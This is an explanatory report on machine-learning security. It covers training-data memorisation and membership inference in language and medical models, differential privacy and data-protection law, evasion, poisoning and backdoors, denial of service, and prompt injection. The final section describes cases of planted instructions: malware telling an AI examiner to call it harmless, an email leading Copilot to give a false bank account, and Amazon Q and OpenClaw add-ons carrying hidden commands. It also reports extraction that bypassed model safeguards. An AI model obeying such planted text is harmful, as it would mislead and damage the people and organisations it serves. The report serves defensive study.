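*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token passage as memorised if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.1%. Because the token probabilities are multiplied together, a model that gives each token a probability of 90% gives the whole passage only about 0.5%. Reaching 0.1% requires an average of about 87% per token, which a model almost never achieves on text it has not memorised.

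### The early attacks

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson et al., 2014) described an attack on a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose depends partly on the patient's genes. An attacker who knew a patient's dose and some background details, such as age and race, could try each genetic variant in the model and see which best fitted the actual dose, allowing for how common each variant was. This identified patients' genetic markers more accurately than guessing did.

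The attack could work even if the model had not memorised any patient's record, because the link between genes and dose holds for all patients, including those whose records were not used in training. A medical textbook that described the link would allow much the same inference, so deleting a patient's record from the training data would do little to protect that patient.

Shokri and colleagues (2017) introduced the modern form of membership inference in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained "shadow" models on data they controlled, recorded how each responded to records it had and had not trained on, and trained a classifier to tell the responses apart. The classifier was right more than 70% of the time against a model trained on hospital stays in Texas. Guessing would have been right half the time, because half of the test records were from the model's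 training data. This result may understate the risk, because Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that the standard shadow-model attack substantially underestimates how much a model leaks, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026).

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They generated 600,000 passages, used the model's confidence to select 1,800 that it might have memorized, and found that 604 came from the training data. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI had collected the text from public web pages, so these details were already online, but the same method could in principle extract private letters from a model trained on them.

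### What the error rates mean

An accuracy of 70% on a test set that is half members says little about a real attack, because members are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might check. Two rates are more useful. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. The attacker most wants to know the precision, or the share of flags that are right, and that also depends on the proportion of members, p:

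> precision = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose a clinic trained a model on 1,000 patients who live in a town of 100,000. An attacker checks everyone in the town with an attack that detects 10% of the people in the training data at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack correctly flags 100 patients and wrongly flags 99 of the other 99,000 people. Just over half of the flags are right, and the attack misses 900 patients.

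A small change in the false-positive rate greatly changes the share of flags that are right. At 1%, the attack would wrongly flag 990 people, and only 9% of flags would be right. For 95% of flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.005%, or about five wrong flags in the whole town.

Many papers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack has an AUC of 1. An attack can have a fairly good AUC and still be unable to identify any individual member with confidence.

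### Size, repetition and overfitting

A model's weights limit how much it can memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by training models on random strings. Such strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on real text memorised until they reached this limit, then relied more on general patterns.

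At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 0.002 bits per token, so it could have memorised only a tiny fraction of the text. But if the insurer fine-tuned the same model on its 50 million tokens of claim files, the capacity would be nearly 600 bits per token, far more than it would need to store every file word for word. A few passes of fine-tuning would not use all of that capacity, because the model already holds other things. The largest model in the study had only 1.5 billion weights, so applying the rate to a model with 8 billion is an extrapolation. Still, the calculation suggests why a small confidential dataset is at more risk than a large public one.

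Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models to test how model size affects these attacks. Larger models were easier to attack when the dataset stayed the same. The pattern disappeared when larger models were given proportionally more data, as developers usually do. The attack's AUC was then highest, at 0.699, against a model with 85 million weights, and was 0.553 against one with a billion.

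Training on the same data repeatedly also raised the risk. One model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after a single pass through its dataset. When Hayes and colleagues made two passes through half the data, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC was 0.744. Frontier developers often make only one pass through most of their text, but someone training on 10,000 records will usually make several.

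Removing duplicate records from training data reduces memorisation less than one might expect. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) reports that a near-duplicate can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact duplicate, and that the usual methods of removing duplicates leave near-duplicates in place. Medical notes might be especially prone to this, since doctors often copy a patient's last note and change a few lines.

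A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Yeom and colleagues showed in 2018 that the size of this gap can limit how well membership inference works, so avoiding overfitting is a sensible precaution. However, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) reports that unusual records remain vulnerable even in models that do not overfit. For example, a patient with a rare disease is more exposed than one with a common complaint, and is also easier to recognise.

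### What language models reveal

Researchers long disagreed about whether membership inference works on large language models, partly because many of the tests were flawed. Those tests compared documents written before a model's training ended with documents written afterwards, so an attack could succeed just by telling old text from new.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer publishes the training data and its order. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to add to the training data. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the training and compared the result with the developer's original model, which had been trained on the same data apart from the added documents.

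Adding a document to the training data once made the model better at predicting it in 85% of pairs, but this seldom revealed which documents were in the training data (the members). The attack compared the model with the original, which no real attacker would have. It had an AUC of 0.767 and detected 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would not be members. Without a comparison model, no method detected more than 1.6% of members.

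The detection rate for scientific papers rose sharply with repetition, from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. Short, formulaic texts were also easier to detect. For posts from a question-and-answer site, the rate after one exposure was 52% when Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for that site.

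It is much easier to tell whether a model trained on a collection of documents than on any one document in it. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the collection at the 5% significance level. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a developer used its archive without being able to prove that the developer used any particular article. But the publisher would need similar documents that the developer had certainly not used, and a closely matched comparison model.

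Successful membership inference does not mean an attacker can recover the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that their attack flagged most confidently on one model, 713 of which were in the training data. They could not extract any of these examples. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised two famous books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost entirely. It could produce a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from the book's first few words.

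*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tried the same with four commercial models through their APIs in 2025. It recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT results required bypassing the models' safeguards. Most attempts on other books recovered less than 10%.

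These results show that models can store training data and that it can sometimes be recovered. But they are a poor guide to the risk for private records, because the web is full of copies of and quotations from *Harry Potter*, whereas a patient's discharge letter might appear in a training set only once.

### What models of patients reveal

The highest figures for leaked private data come from fine-tuned models. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to diagnose patients, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of its first diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%. When the researchers gave the model part of each training record to continue, its answers contained 3,192 items of legally protected information, including 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names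 and 79 locations.

Some of these findings are less alarming than they sound. Anyone repeating the test would already need part of the patient's record. The paper's example of a name is a doctor's signature on a scan report, which means many of the 901 may not be patients. Some of the matching text was also routine wording. When prompted with 500 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model reproduced a run of at least 30 tokens 28% of the time, but the original model, which had never trained on these records, still did so 7% of the time.

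Li and colleagues left names and dates in the records to see what the model would memorise. A hospital would normally remove them before training, but its software might miss some. When the researchers read 200 outputs themselves, they found 30 protected items that their detection tool had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details such as drug use and family trauma.

Stopping training when the model was most accurate also did not prevent memorisation. A second model, already adapted to medicine, diagnosed best after seven passes through the data, but memorisation had begun to rise after three or four. A hospital that chose the most accurate version would have chosen one that had memorised information about some of its patients.

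Other models train on medical codes instead of written notes, learning to predict the next item in a patient's sequence of diagnoses, drugs and test results. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested whether one such model would reveal infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness among the patients it had trained on. Given only demographic details, the model identified these conditions little better than chance. Given the first 50 codes of a record, with any direct mention of the condition removed, it identified them with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75.

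A model that predicts a patient's diagnosis may be inferring it, as a good doctor might, rather than reproducing a memorised record. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is a reasonable inference from the test result. In another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when the prompt revealed little except a history of falls. The model might have memorised this, or it might have learned that people with a history of falls often drink. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest changing details such as the patient's age to see whether the prediction changes, but a prediction based on a general pattern could also change with age.

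Comparing patients in the training data with similar patients outside it shows more clearly whether a model has memorized individual diagnoses. Stibbe and colleagues did this with a model trained on data from 228,508 patients. They took 300 patients with depression from the training data and 300 from outside it, gave the model just enough of each history to identify the patient uniquely, and generated 20 continuations for each. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for the others. So the model had learned something about who gets depression, but the test showed no sign that it had memorized which patients in its training data had it.

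To detect weaker memorisation, Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model with a random label, A or B, at the end of each patient's history. The history didn't help to predict the label, so a model could do better than chance only by memorising. The AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data, barely better than guessing. When they deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, the AUC was 1.000. This shows that the test can detect extensive memorisation, and that overtraining on a small dataset can raise the risk from negligible to nearly complete.

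How much a model reveals also depends on its type. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients in a set of emergency-department records. They found a measurable effect on 93.5% of training records for random forests, which combine many decision trees, compared with 3.6% for a neural network and 0.8% for logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. Random forests are common in hospitals and take little computing power to train, so a model's size and the computing power used to train it don't reliably indicate how much it has memorised. An attacker with access to one model would detect far fewer records than researchers who can compare 200.

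Memorisation can harm patients even if nobody attacks the model. Knolle and colleagues found that when patients came back with a new condition, a model trained on their earlier, healthier records was more likely to miss it. They sometimes detected an effect on heart recordings made more than 25 years later. Removing names from the training data makes this harder to fix, because the hospital can no longer tell which returning patients' records were used in training.

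### When a leak harms someone

Whether a person's record was in a model's training data is sometimes sensitive in itself. If a model was trained only on the records of an addiction clinic's patients, finding a neighbour's record in the training data reveals that the neighbour went to the clinic. The same finding reveals less if the model was trained on every admission to a large city hospital, because it shows only that the neighbour was once a patient there. An attacker who needs the neighbour's full medical record to run a membership test already knows far more than the test could reveal.

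*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that researchers exaggerate the danger of these attacks. It considers an attack a real threat only if the attack works on an accurate model that does not overfit, requires reasonable resources, and is right at least 95% of the time when 10% of candidates are members. Below 95%, it argues, a person flagged by the attack can plausibly deny having been in the data. The data must also allow the attacker to learn something new and sensitive. The paper concludes that existing attacks do not meet these criteria under realistic conditions.

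Plausible deniability protects people less outside a courtroom. In the clinic example, a flag raises the chance that someone is a patient from 1% to about 50%. An employer choosing between two applicants might think that enough to reject one, and the applicant would never find out. If the employer rejected everyone flagged, 99 of the people harmed would never have been to the clinic. Under a 95% standard, these false accusations count as evidence that the attack is weak, but they are also part of the harm it does.

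Jebreel and colleagues' argument is stronger for the typical case. Most people in a large dataset have ordinary records that appear once, and the measurements above suggest that a well-trained model reveals almost nothing about them as individuals. The people at risk are those with unusual or repeated records and those in small datasets, and an average over all patients can easily hide their risk.

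Reconstructing someone's private attributes can harm them even if the model memorised nothing. If a model correctly identifies someone as likely to have HIV, they lose as much privacy when it inferred this from a blood test as when it memorised the diagnosis. Cleaning the training data would not prevent such inferences, so the owner would need to limit who can query the model and what they can ask it.

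### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is the main technical defence against memorisation. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. If D and D′ are datasets that differ by a single record, and S is any set of models that training might produce, then

> Pr(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by limiting how much each example can affect each weight update and then adding random noise.

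The guarantee applies to every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. The definition implies that no membership attack can have a true-positive rate above e^ε × FPR + δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can detect at most 0.27% of members. In the clinic example, that is about three patients, alongside 99 wrong flags. With ε = 4.6, the limit rises to about 10%, the rate in the original example. With ε = 7, the definition sets no limit at that false-positive rate, although an actual attack might still fail.

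The noise added by differential privacy makes a model less accurate. Fredrikson and colleagues simulated clinical trials of warfarin dosing and found that privacy settings strong enough to stop their attack would have exposed patients to more strokes, bleeding and deaths. In 2025, Google published VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights trained with differential privacy at ε = 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

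Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare cases. A model can learn a common disease from thousands of patients while limiting the influence of each one, but it may have only three examples of a rare disease. Knolle and colleagues cite research by Feldman and Zhang suggesting that some memorisation is necessary for the best performance on data with many rare cases. Patients with rare diseases may therefore need the most protection from memorisation while also depending on it for an accurate diagnosis.

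The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a patient has 40 notes in the dataset and the developer protects each note separately, the patient's protection is much weaker than the published ε suggests. A hospital should ask for a guarantee that covers all of a patient's data together, though this requires more noise.

Jebreel and colleagues think such a loss of accuracy is often unnecessary because membership inference is a weak threat. They may be right about a model trained on hundreds of thousands of ordinary records and available only to hospital staff. The case for differential privacy is stronger if a clinic plans to publish a model trained on 1,000 patients' records, because the clinic can't recall the model if someone later finds a better attack.

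### Data-protection law and orders to delete models

If a model contains personal data, its owner has legal duties towards the people in the training data. European regulators have disagreed about when a model does. In July 2024 the data-protection authority in Hamburg argued that large language models do not store personal data. In December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, wrote in its Opinion 28/2024 that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must decide case by case.

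Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the GDPR mentions cost, time and available technology as relevant factors. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is a suitable measure for this legal test.

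By this standard, the model that Li and colleagues trained on unedited records would probably count as personal data, since it produced names and dates from them. The model that Stibbe and colleagues trained on 228,508 patients is much more likely to count as anonymous, although a regulator might want to see stronger attacks fail first. If someone steals the weights of a model that counts as personal data, the organisation that held it must generally tell its regulator within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A hospital that has never tested its model for memorisation would not know whether it had to notify anyone.

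The definition of personal data has since become less certain. In a case about a bank's shareholders and creditors, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that data in which codes replace names may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people, but not for a recipient that can't. In November the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR. By that reasoning, the same weights might be personal data for the hospital that trained them and anonymous for a company that licenses them.

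In a copyright case, a German court considered whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce. The court in Munich found in November 2025 that both the lyrics in the output and the memorised lyrics inside the model could be infringing copies. Ahmed and colleagues note that the ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

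The worst outcome for an owner is an order to delete the model. The European board wrote that regulators may order this if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data. Cooper and colleagues point out that American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include a model that has memorised a copyrighted book.

The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models because of how they obtained the training data, whether or not the models revealed any of it. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models developed with customers' photos. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it required Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to delete photos of shoppers and the models built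 from them. All three companies settled, so the cases did not test the limits of the commission's powers.

A deletion order applies to every copy of a model, so a backup does not help. The owner may lose the data as well. If a regulator made the insurer delete its claim files along with its model, the insurer would have to find other claims it could lawfully use and pay specialists to label them.

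## What an organisation loses when its model is manipulated or unavailable

An attacker who makes a model give wrong answers or stop answering can do damage comparable to a regulator's order to delete it. The attacker can often profit from this without copying anything.

### How a business comes to depend on a model

A bank might first use a fraud model to rank suspicious payments for its staff to check. If the ranking proves reliable, the bank may let the model block payments by itself and move most of the staff to other work. It then can't easily return to manual checking, because too few people are left who know how to do it. The bank would therefore lose far more if the model failed than it would have at the start, even though the model would cost no more to rebuild.

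Antivirus software is critical from the first day because nobody could inspect every program that a company's computers open. A hospital model that marks possible tumours is less critical as long as a radiologist reads every scan with equal care. But SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* points out that people tend to believe a computer's output whether or not it is accurate, so the radiologist's care may slip and the check may protect patients less than the hospital assumes.

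Some companies sell the answers their model produces. Anthropic, for example, averaged about $185 million a day in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A one-day outage would cost it less than that, because subscribers pay by the month and many other customers would come back the next day. In a long outage, customers would switch to competitors.

A sudden failure can cost much more than a model's long-run value suggests. The bank in the earlier example gained only $2 million a year from having its own model, because it could license a product that stopped nearly as much fraud. But installing that product would take time, and until it was running, losing a model that prevents $50 million of fraud a year would cost the bank about $137,000 a day.

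### Evasion

Evasion means crafting an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. It works because training gives a model only an approximate boundary between, say, safe and dangerous files, so some dangerous files fall on the wrong side. The attacker starts with an input x and looks for a change δ such that

> f(x + δ) = o

where f is the model and o is the answer the attacker wants. The changed input must still do its job. Altered malware has to run, and an altered payment has to move money.

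The attacker needs a way to submit inputs and some sign of the result. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes shift the answer fastest, while one who sees only the model's confidence scores can try small changes and keep those that help. If the model returns only "yes" or "no" and the number of queries is limited, the search is much slower. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in which attacks always worked when the attacker knew everything about the model, but worked at most a third of the time when the attacker's knowledge was imperfect.

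Evasion leaves the weights unchanged, and the model still gives the right answers to everyone else, so routine accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the attack.

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass Cylance's antivirus software, which used a neural network to classify programs as safe or malicious. They found that the network was much more likely to classify a file as safe if it contained certain text from a video game. Adding this text to the end of a malicious program made it look safe, and the program still worked.

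The researchers' account in the AI Incident Database reports a success rate of 100% for the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and nearly 90% for a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, puts the rate at about 85% and says Cylance's own tests found 50%. Even 50% would be a serious failure, because an unskilled attacker could use the method on any malicious program without rewriting it.

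Cylance sent customers a fix within three days. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop that particular text from working but thought the network almost certainly had other similar weaknesses. It advised keeping older methods, such as fixed rules and lists of known malware, alongside machine learning.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the Cylance case as an exercise rather than an incident because researchers carried it out. If criminals had found the flaw first, Cylance's customers would have borne most of the loss, because the malware would have infected their computers.

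### What evasion could cost a bank

A bank's losses from fraud are easy to calculate if the bank knows how much of it the model stops:

> monthly loss = attempts × average amount × (1 − share stopped)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank sees 10,000 fraud attempts a month, averaging $400 each. Its model stops 80% of them, so the bank loses $0.8 million a month. If criminals learn to evade the model and it stops only 50%, losses rise to $2 million. The criminals gain the extra $1.2 million a month without having a copy of the model.

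If the bank spent $600,000 building the model, the extra losses would exceed that sum after 15 days and reach $14.4 million, or 24 times the cost of the model, after a year. A bank that based its security budget on what the model cost to build would spend far too little on detecting evasion.

The total loss depends heavily on how quickly the bank responds. At $40,000 a day, a gap that the bank closes in three days costs $120,000. AI Village, a community of security researchers and data scientists, recommended that owners of models that face attackers measure how long it takes someone to find a way past the model and how long the owner takes to respond.

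The example may understate the loss, because criminals who find a gap will probably use it more. If the number of attempts doubled and the model stopped half of them, the bank would lose $4 million a month. However, a bank that noticed the rise could hold more payments for checking, although this would annoy honest customers.

Fraud figures do not show how often fraudulent payments get past a bank's model. MITRE (2026) reports that financial fraud cost banks $13.7 billion in 2024, but that total does not separate those payments from ones that a deceived customer made willingly.

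The loss may fall on a bank's customer rather than on the bank. Caixin Global's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing resident named Li, who moved her savings to a new account after a caller posing as a police officer told her to. Scammers then took 430,000 yuan (about $60,000) from it within minutes, although the bank was supposed to verify the transfer by face recognition. If a bank can leave such losses with its customers, it has less reason to fix the model.

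### Rehearsing on a copy

When a bank's fraud model blocks a criminal's payment, the bank may cancel the stolen card, close the account and use the attempt as a training example. A criminal with a copy of the model can test thousands of payments without risking any of this, then send the bank only those most likely to succeed. The copy does not have to be perfect, because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes.

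Researchers at Silent Break Security found a way to get messages past the email filter that Proofpoint provides to businesses. They noticed that the filter added its scores to the technical information attached to each message. They sent many emails, collected the scores and trained their own model to predict them. From this copy they learned which words improved a message's score, and they used those words to get messages past the real filter. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records the weakness in the US government's public database of software flaws.

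Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied engine detected only spam, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a second engine that the method could not copy. It also said that the copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint had reason to play down the flaw, but a message that gets past one part of a filter may still be blocked.

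In 2022, Norton's researchers found that criminals had altered company logos on fake login pages to fool a commercial detector. According to MITRE, the altered logos got past the model used to detect imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detector still caught the pages.

Several companies have tried such attacks on their own products. MITRE describes an exercise in which Microsoft's staff broke into one of the company's internal services with a valid account, took the model and its training data, prepared misleading inputs offline and used them successfully on the live service. Kaspersky's researchers, who had less to work with, trained a substitute model on the verdicts of the company's malware detector. Most of the malicious files they altered to fool the substitute also fooled the detector.

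A stolen copy of a model becomes less useful as the original changes. AI Village notes that malware models need retraining about once a month and spam models perhaps once a week. A thief who spent three weeks preparing an attack on a spam filter might therefore find that it no longer worked. Raff and colleagues think even quarterly retraining would help, although a model retrained on similar data may keep many of its old mistakes.

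What a copy is worth to a criminal therefore depends on how much more fraud it makes possible, and for how long.

### Fake faces and real money

In the best-known case of criminals profiting from evasion, two people in Shanghai surnamed Wu and Zhou had set up a shell company and needed to pass a face check on a government tax platform to issue invoices. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, they bought high-quality photographs and personal details on the black market and used an app to turn the photographs into videos of people nodding and blinking. They fed these videos to the platform in place of a live picture from a phone's camera. Their company then issued fake invoices to its clients.

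The prosecutors' figure in this case, which the South China Morning Post gives as 500 million yuan or $76.2 million, was the face value of the fake invoices. MITRE lists the case as a real incident in which the pair "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million", and MITRE (2023) describes that sum as losses. But the state loses only the tax that a business avoids by using a fake invoice. If these were value-added tax invoices, the tax on 500 million yuan would be 85 million yuan, or about $13 million, even at 17%, the highest rate in China in those years. Wu and Zhou would have earned only what their clients paid for the invoices. Zhu, in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, reports that the court jailed two people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan, or about $11,000.

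The face-matching model may have worked correctly, since the faces in the videos did match the stolen identities. The weak point was that the platform accepted whatever the phone sent. Raff and colleagues argue that a different check, such as registering in person and receiving a cryptographic key, would have helped more than a better model.

A cruder fraud in California caused a more definite loss. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims under stolen identities. The state used the company ID.me to compare each applicant's photo with an identity document. According to MITRE, the man obtained fake driving licences with photos of himself in various wigs, then wore the same wig in each matching selfie. He withdrew at least $3.4 million before the state and ID.me noticed.

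Criminals can now buy tools for this kind of work, so they need far less skill than Wu and Zhou did. In October 2024, the security company Cato Networks found a program on sale called ProKYC that produces fake identity documents and matching videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges.

### Poisoning

Poisoning means changing a model's training data or weights so that it learns or does what the attacker wants. To poison the data, an attacker has to get examples or labels into the next round of training. Many organisations make this possible by training on customers' reports, buying labels from outside firms or collecting data from the web. MITRE describes a study of ten popular datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. For all ten, enough expired websites were for sale that a buyer could have replaced part of the data.

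An attacker can poison a model's weights directly without taking a copy, but needs permission to change the file. In 2023, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private software repositories that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. About 70% would have let an outsider alter the contents, and the repositories held more than 1,000 different AI models.

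Poisoning can make a model less accurate overall, or it can create a back door, which is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer for particular inputs. A general loss of accuracy is easier to notice, because a model with a back door may pass every ordinary test. The wrong answers continue until the owner finds the cause and retrains the model on clean data. If a supplier sells the model, all of its customers may be harmed before the supplier learns of the problem.

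The known cases are fairly crude. In 2015, according to *Security and Privacy*, an antivirus company accused a competitor of uploading harmless files labelled as viruses to make the company's product raise false alarms and irritate its customers. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. In 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed someone uploading many slightly altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share samples. Some of the copies did not run, but detectors still classified them as ransomware. Nobody established who had uploaded them or why.

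Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic against most companies, partly because owners have inexpensive defences. An owner can digitally sign each example and its label, which would reveal any later change, and can restore an older version of the data. Signatures do not help if an example was false when the owner collected it, as in the 2015 allegation.

### Denial of service

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its users. An attacker can do this by flooding the system with requests, and models are attractive targets because each answer takes a lot of computing. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, only a way to send requests. The model's output stops or arrives too late to be useful.

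A few requests may be enough to make a service unavailable if each one causes a lot of work. In January 2023, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp tested MathGPT, a public website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn maths questions into computer code and then ran the code. According to MITRE, one typed instruction led the model to write a program that never finished, and the site stopped responding until its server restarted. Stumpp also obtained the site's access key for GPT-3, which a criminal could have used to run up charges at the owner's expense. The website failed because it ran whatever code the model wrote, while the model itself worked throughout.

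When a fraud model stops responding, its owner has to choose between accepting every payment and accepting none. Suppose the bank in the example handles 5 million payments a month. If it accepts everything, a day without the model costs about $133,000 in fraud, compared with $27,000 on a normal day. If it accepts nothing, it delays about 167,000 payments to stop 333 fraudulent ones, and most of the cost falls on shops and customers.

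If the bank accepts everything while the model is down, the attacker can commit fraud, and if it accepts nothing, the attacker can demand money to stop the attack. The bank can limit the damage with a simple set of fixed rules for emergencies. If these rules stopped 50% of fraud, a day's outage would cost about $67,000.

### Language models that take actions

An attacker can also make a language model misjudge an input by hiding instructions in it, which security researchers call prompt injection. In June 2025, Check Point, a security company, found a malicious program containing an instruction that told any AI system examining it to report that it was harmless. The instruction did not work on the models Check Point tried, and the program seemed unfinished. But it shows that malware writers have begun to prepare for language models as well as older detectors like Cylance's.

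An organisation can lose more when its model can act as well as answer. In a 2024 exercise, researchers at the security company Zenity emailed an organisation that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's messages and files. When an employee asked the assistant for a supplier's bank details, it gave the researchers' account number instead. The employer would have lost any money the employee then sent, even though the employee had followed the normal procedure.

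Similar weaknesses appeared in 2025 and 2026, and MITRE lists several:

| Date | System | What happened | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Researchers showed that an email could make it send out company data, even if nobody opened the email | None known; Microsoft fixed the flaw |
| July 2025 | Amazon Q, a coding assistant | An intruder added instructions to delete users' files, and Amazon released the altered version | None; an error in the added code stopped it from running |
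| January 2026 | OpenClaw, a personal assistant | A researcher published an add-on with hidden instructions, and 16 people ran it within eight hours | None; the add-on only displayed a warning |
| February 2026 | OpenClaw | Researchers used a web page to gain lasting control of the assistant | None; it was a demonstration |

Only the Amazon case involved a real intruder, and luck prevented the damage. None of the four cases required a copy of the model or a change to its weights. The possible losses depended on what the assistant had permission to do, so an owner could reduce them by removing permissions, without changing the model.

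### Does simpler fraud pay better?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies face little risk from sophisticated attacks on their models, because criminals have easier ways to get what they want. Someone who has broken into a hospital's computer systems can change a diagnosis by editing the patient's record, which is much simpler than altering a scan to make a model misread it. Malware writers can hide a program from many detectors with ready-made tools that use no machine learning. Most criminals who attack hospitals use ransomware, which pays well and does not involve the hospital's models.

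Other fake-invoice cases in China seem to support this view. Yicai Global's *Tax, Finance Experts Suspected as Shanghai Cracks USD830 Million Fake Invoices Case* (2022) describes a group that exploited tax concessions to issue 5.6 billion yuan of fake invoices, about 11 times as much as Wu and Zhou. Chen's *Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking* (2023) describes a gang that hacked into a system, inflated a company's recorded oil stocks and issued more than 100 billion yuan of invoices. But the first group had 48 suspects, or about 117 million yuan each. If Wu and Zhou worked alone, they issued 250 million yuan each, so fooling the face check may have been quite an efficient way for two people to commit fraud.

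Raff and colleagues also offer a cost model. It compares an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning one trained to resist evasion. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training them can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The cost model assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model fails on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The average cost per decision is then

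> ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
>
> robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the two models break even when

> z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and attacked in 1% of cases, a robust version is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. If robust training also adds a cost D per decision, it is justified only if each mistake costs at least D ÷ (Ap − z), where A is the original model's accuracy, p is the share of cases attacked and z is the accuracy lost to robust training.

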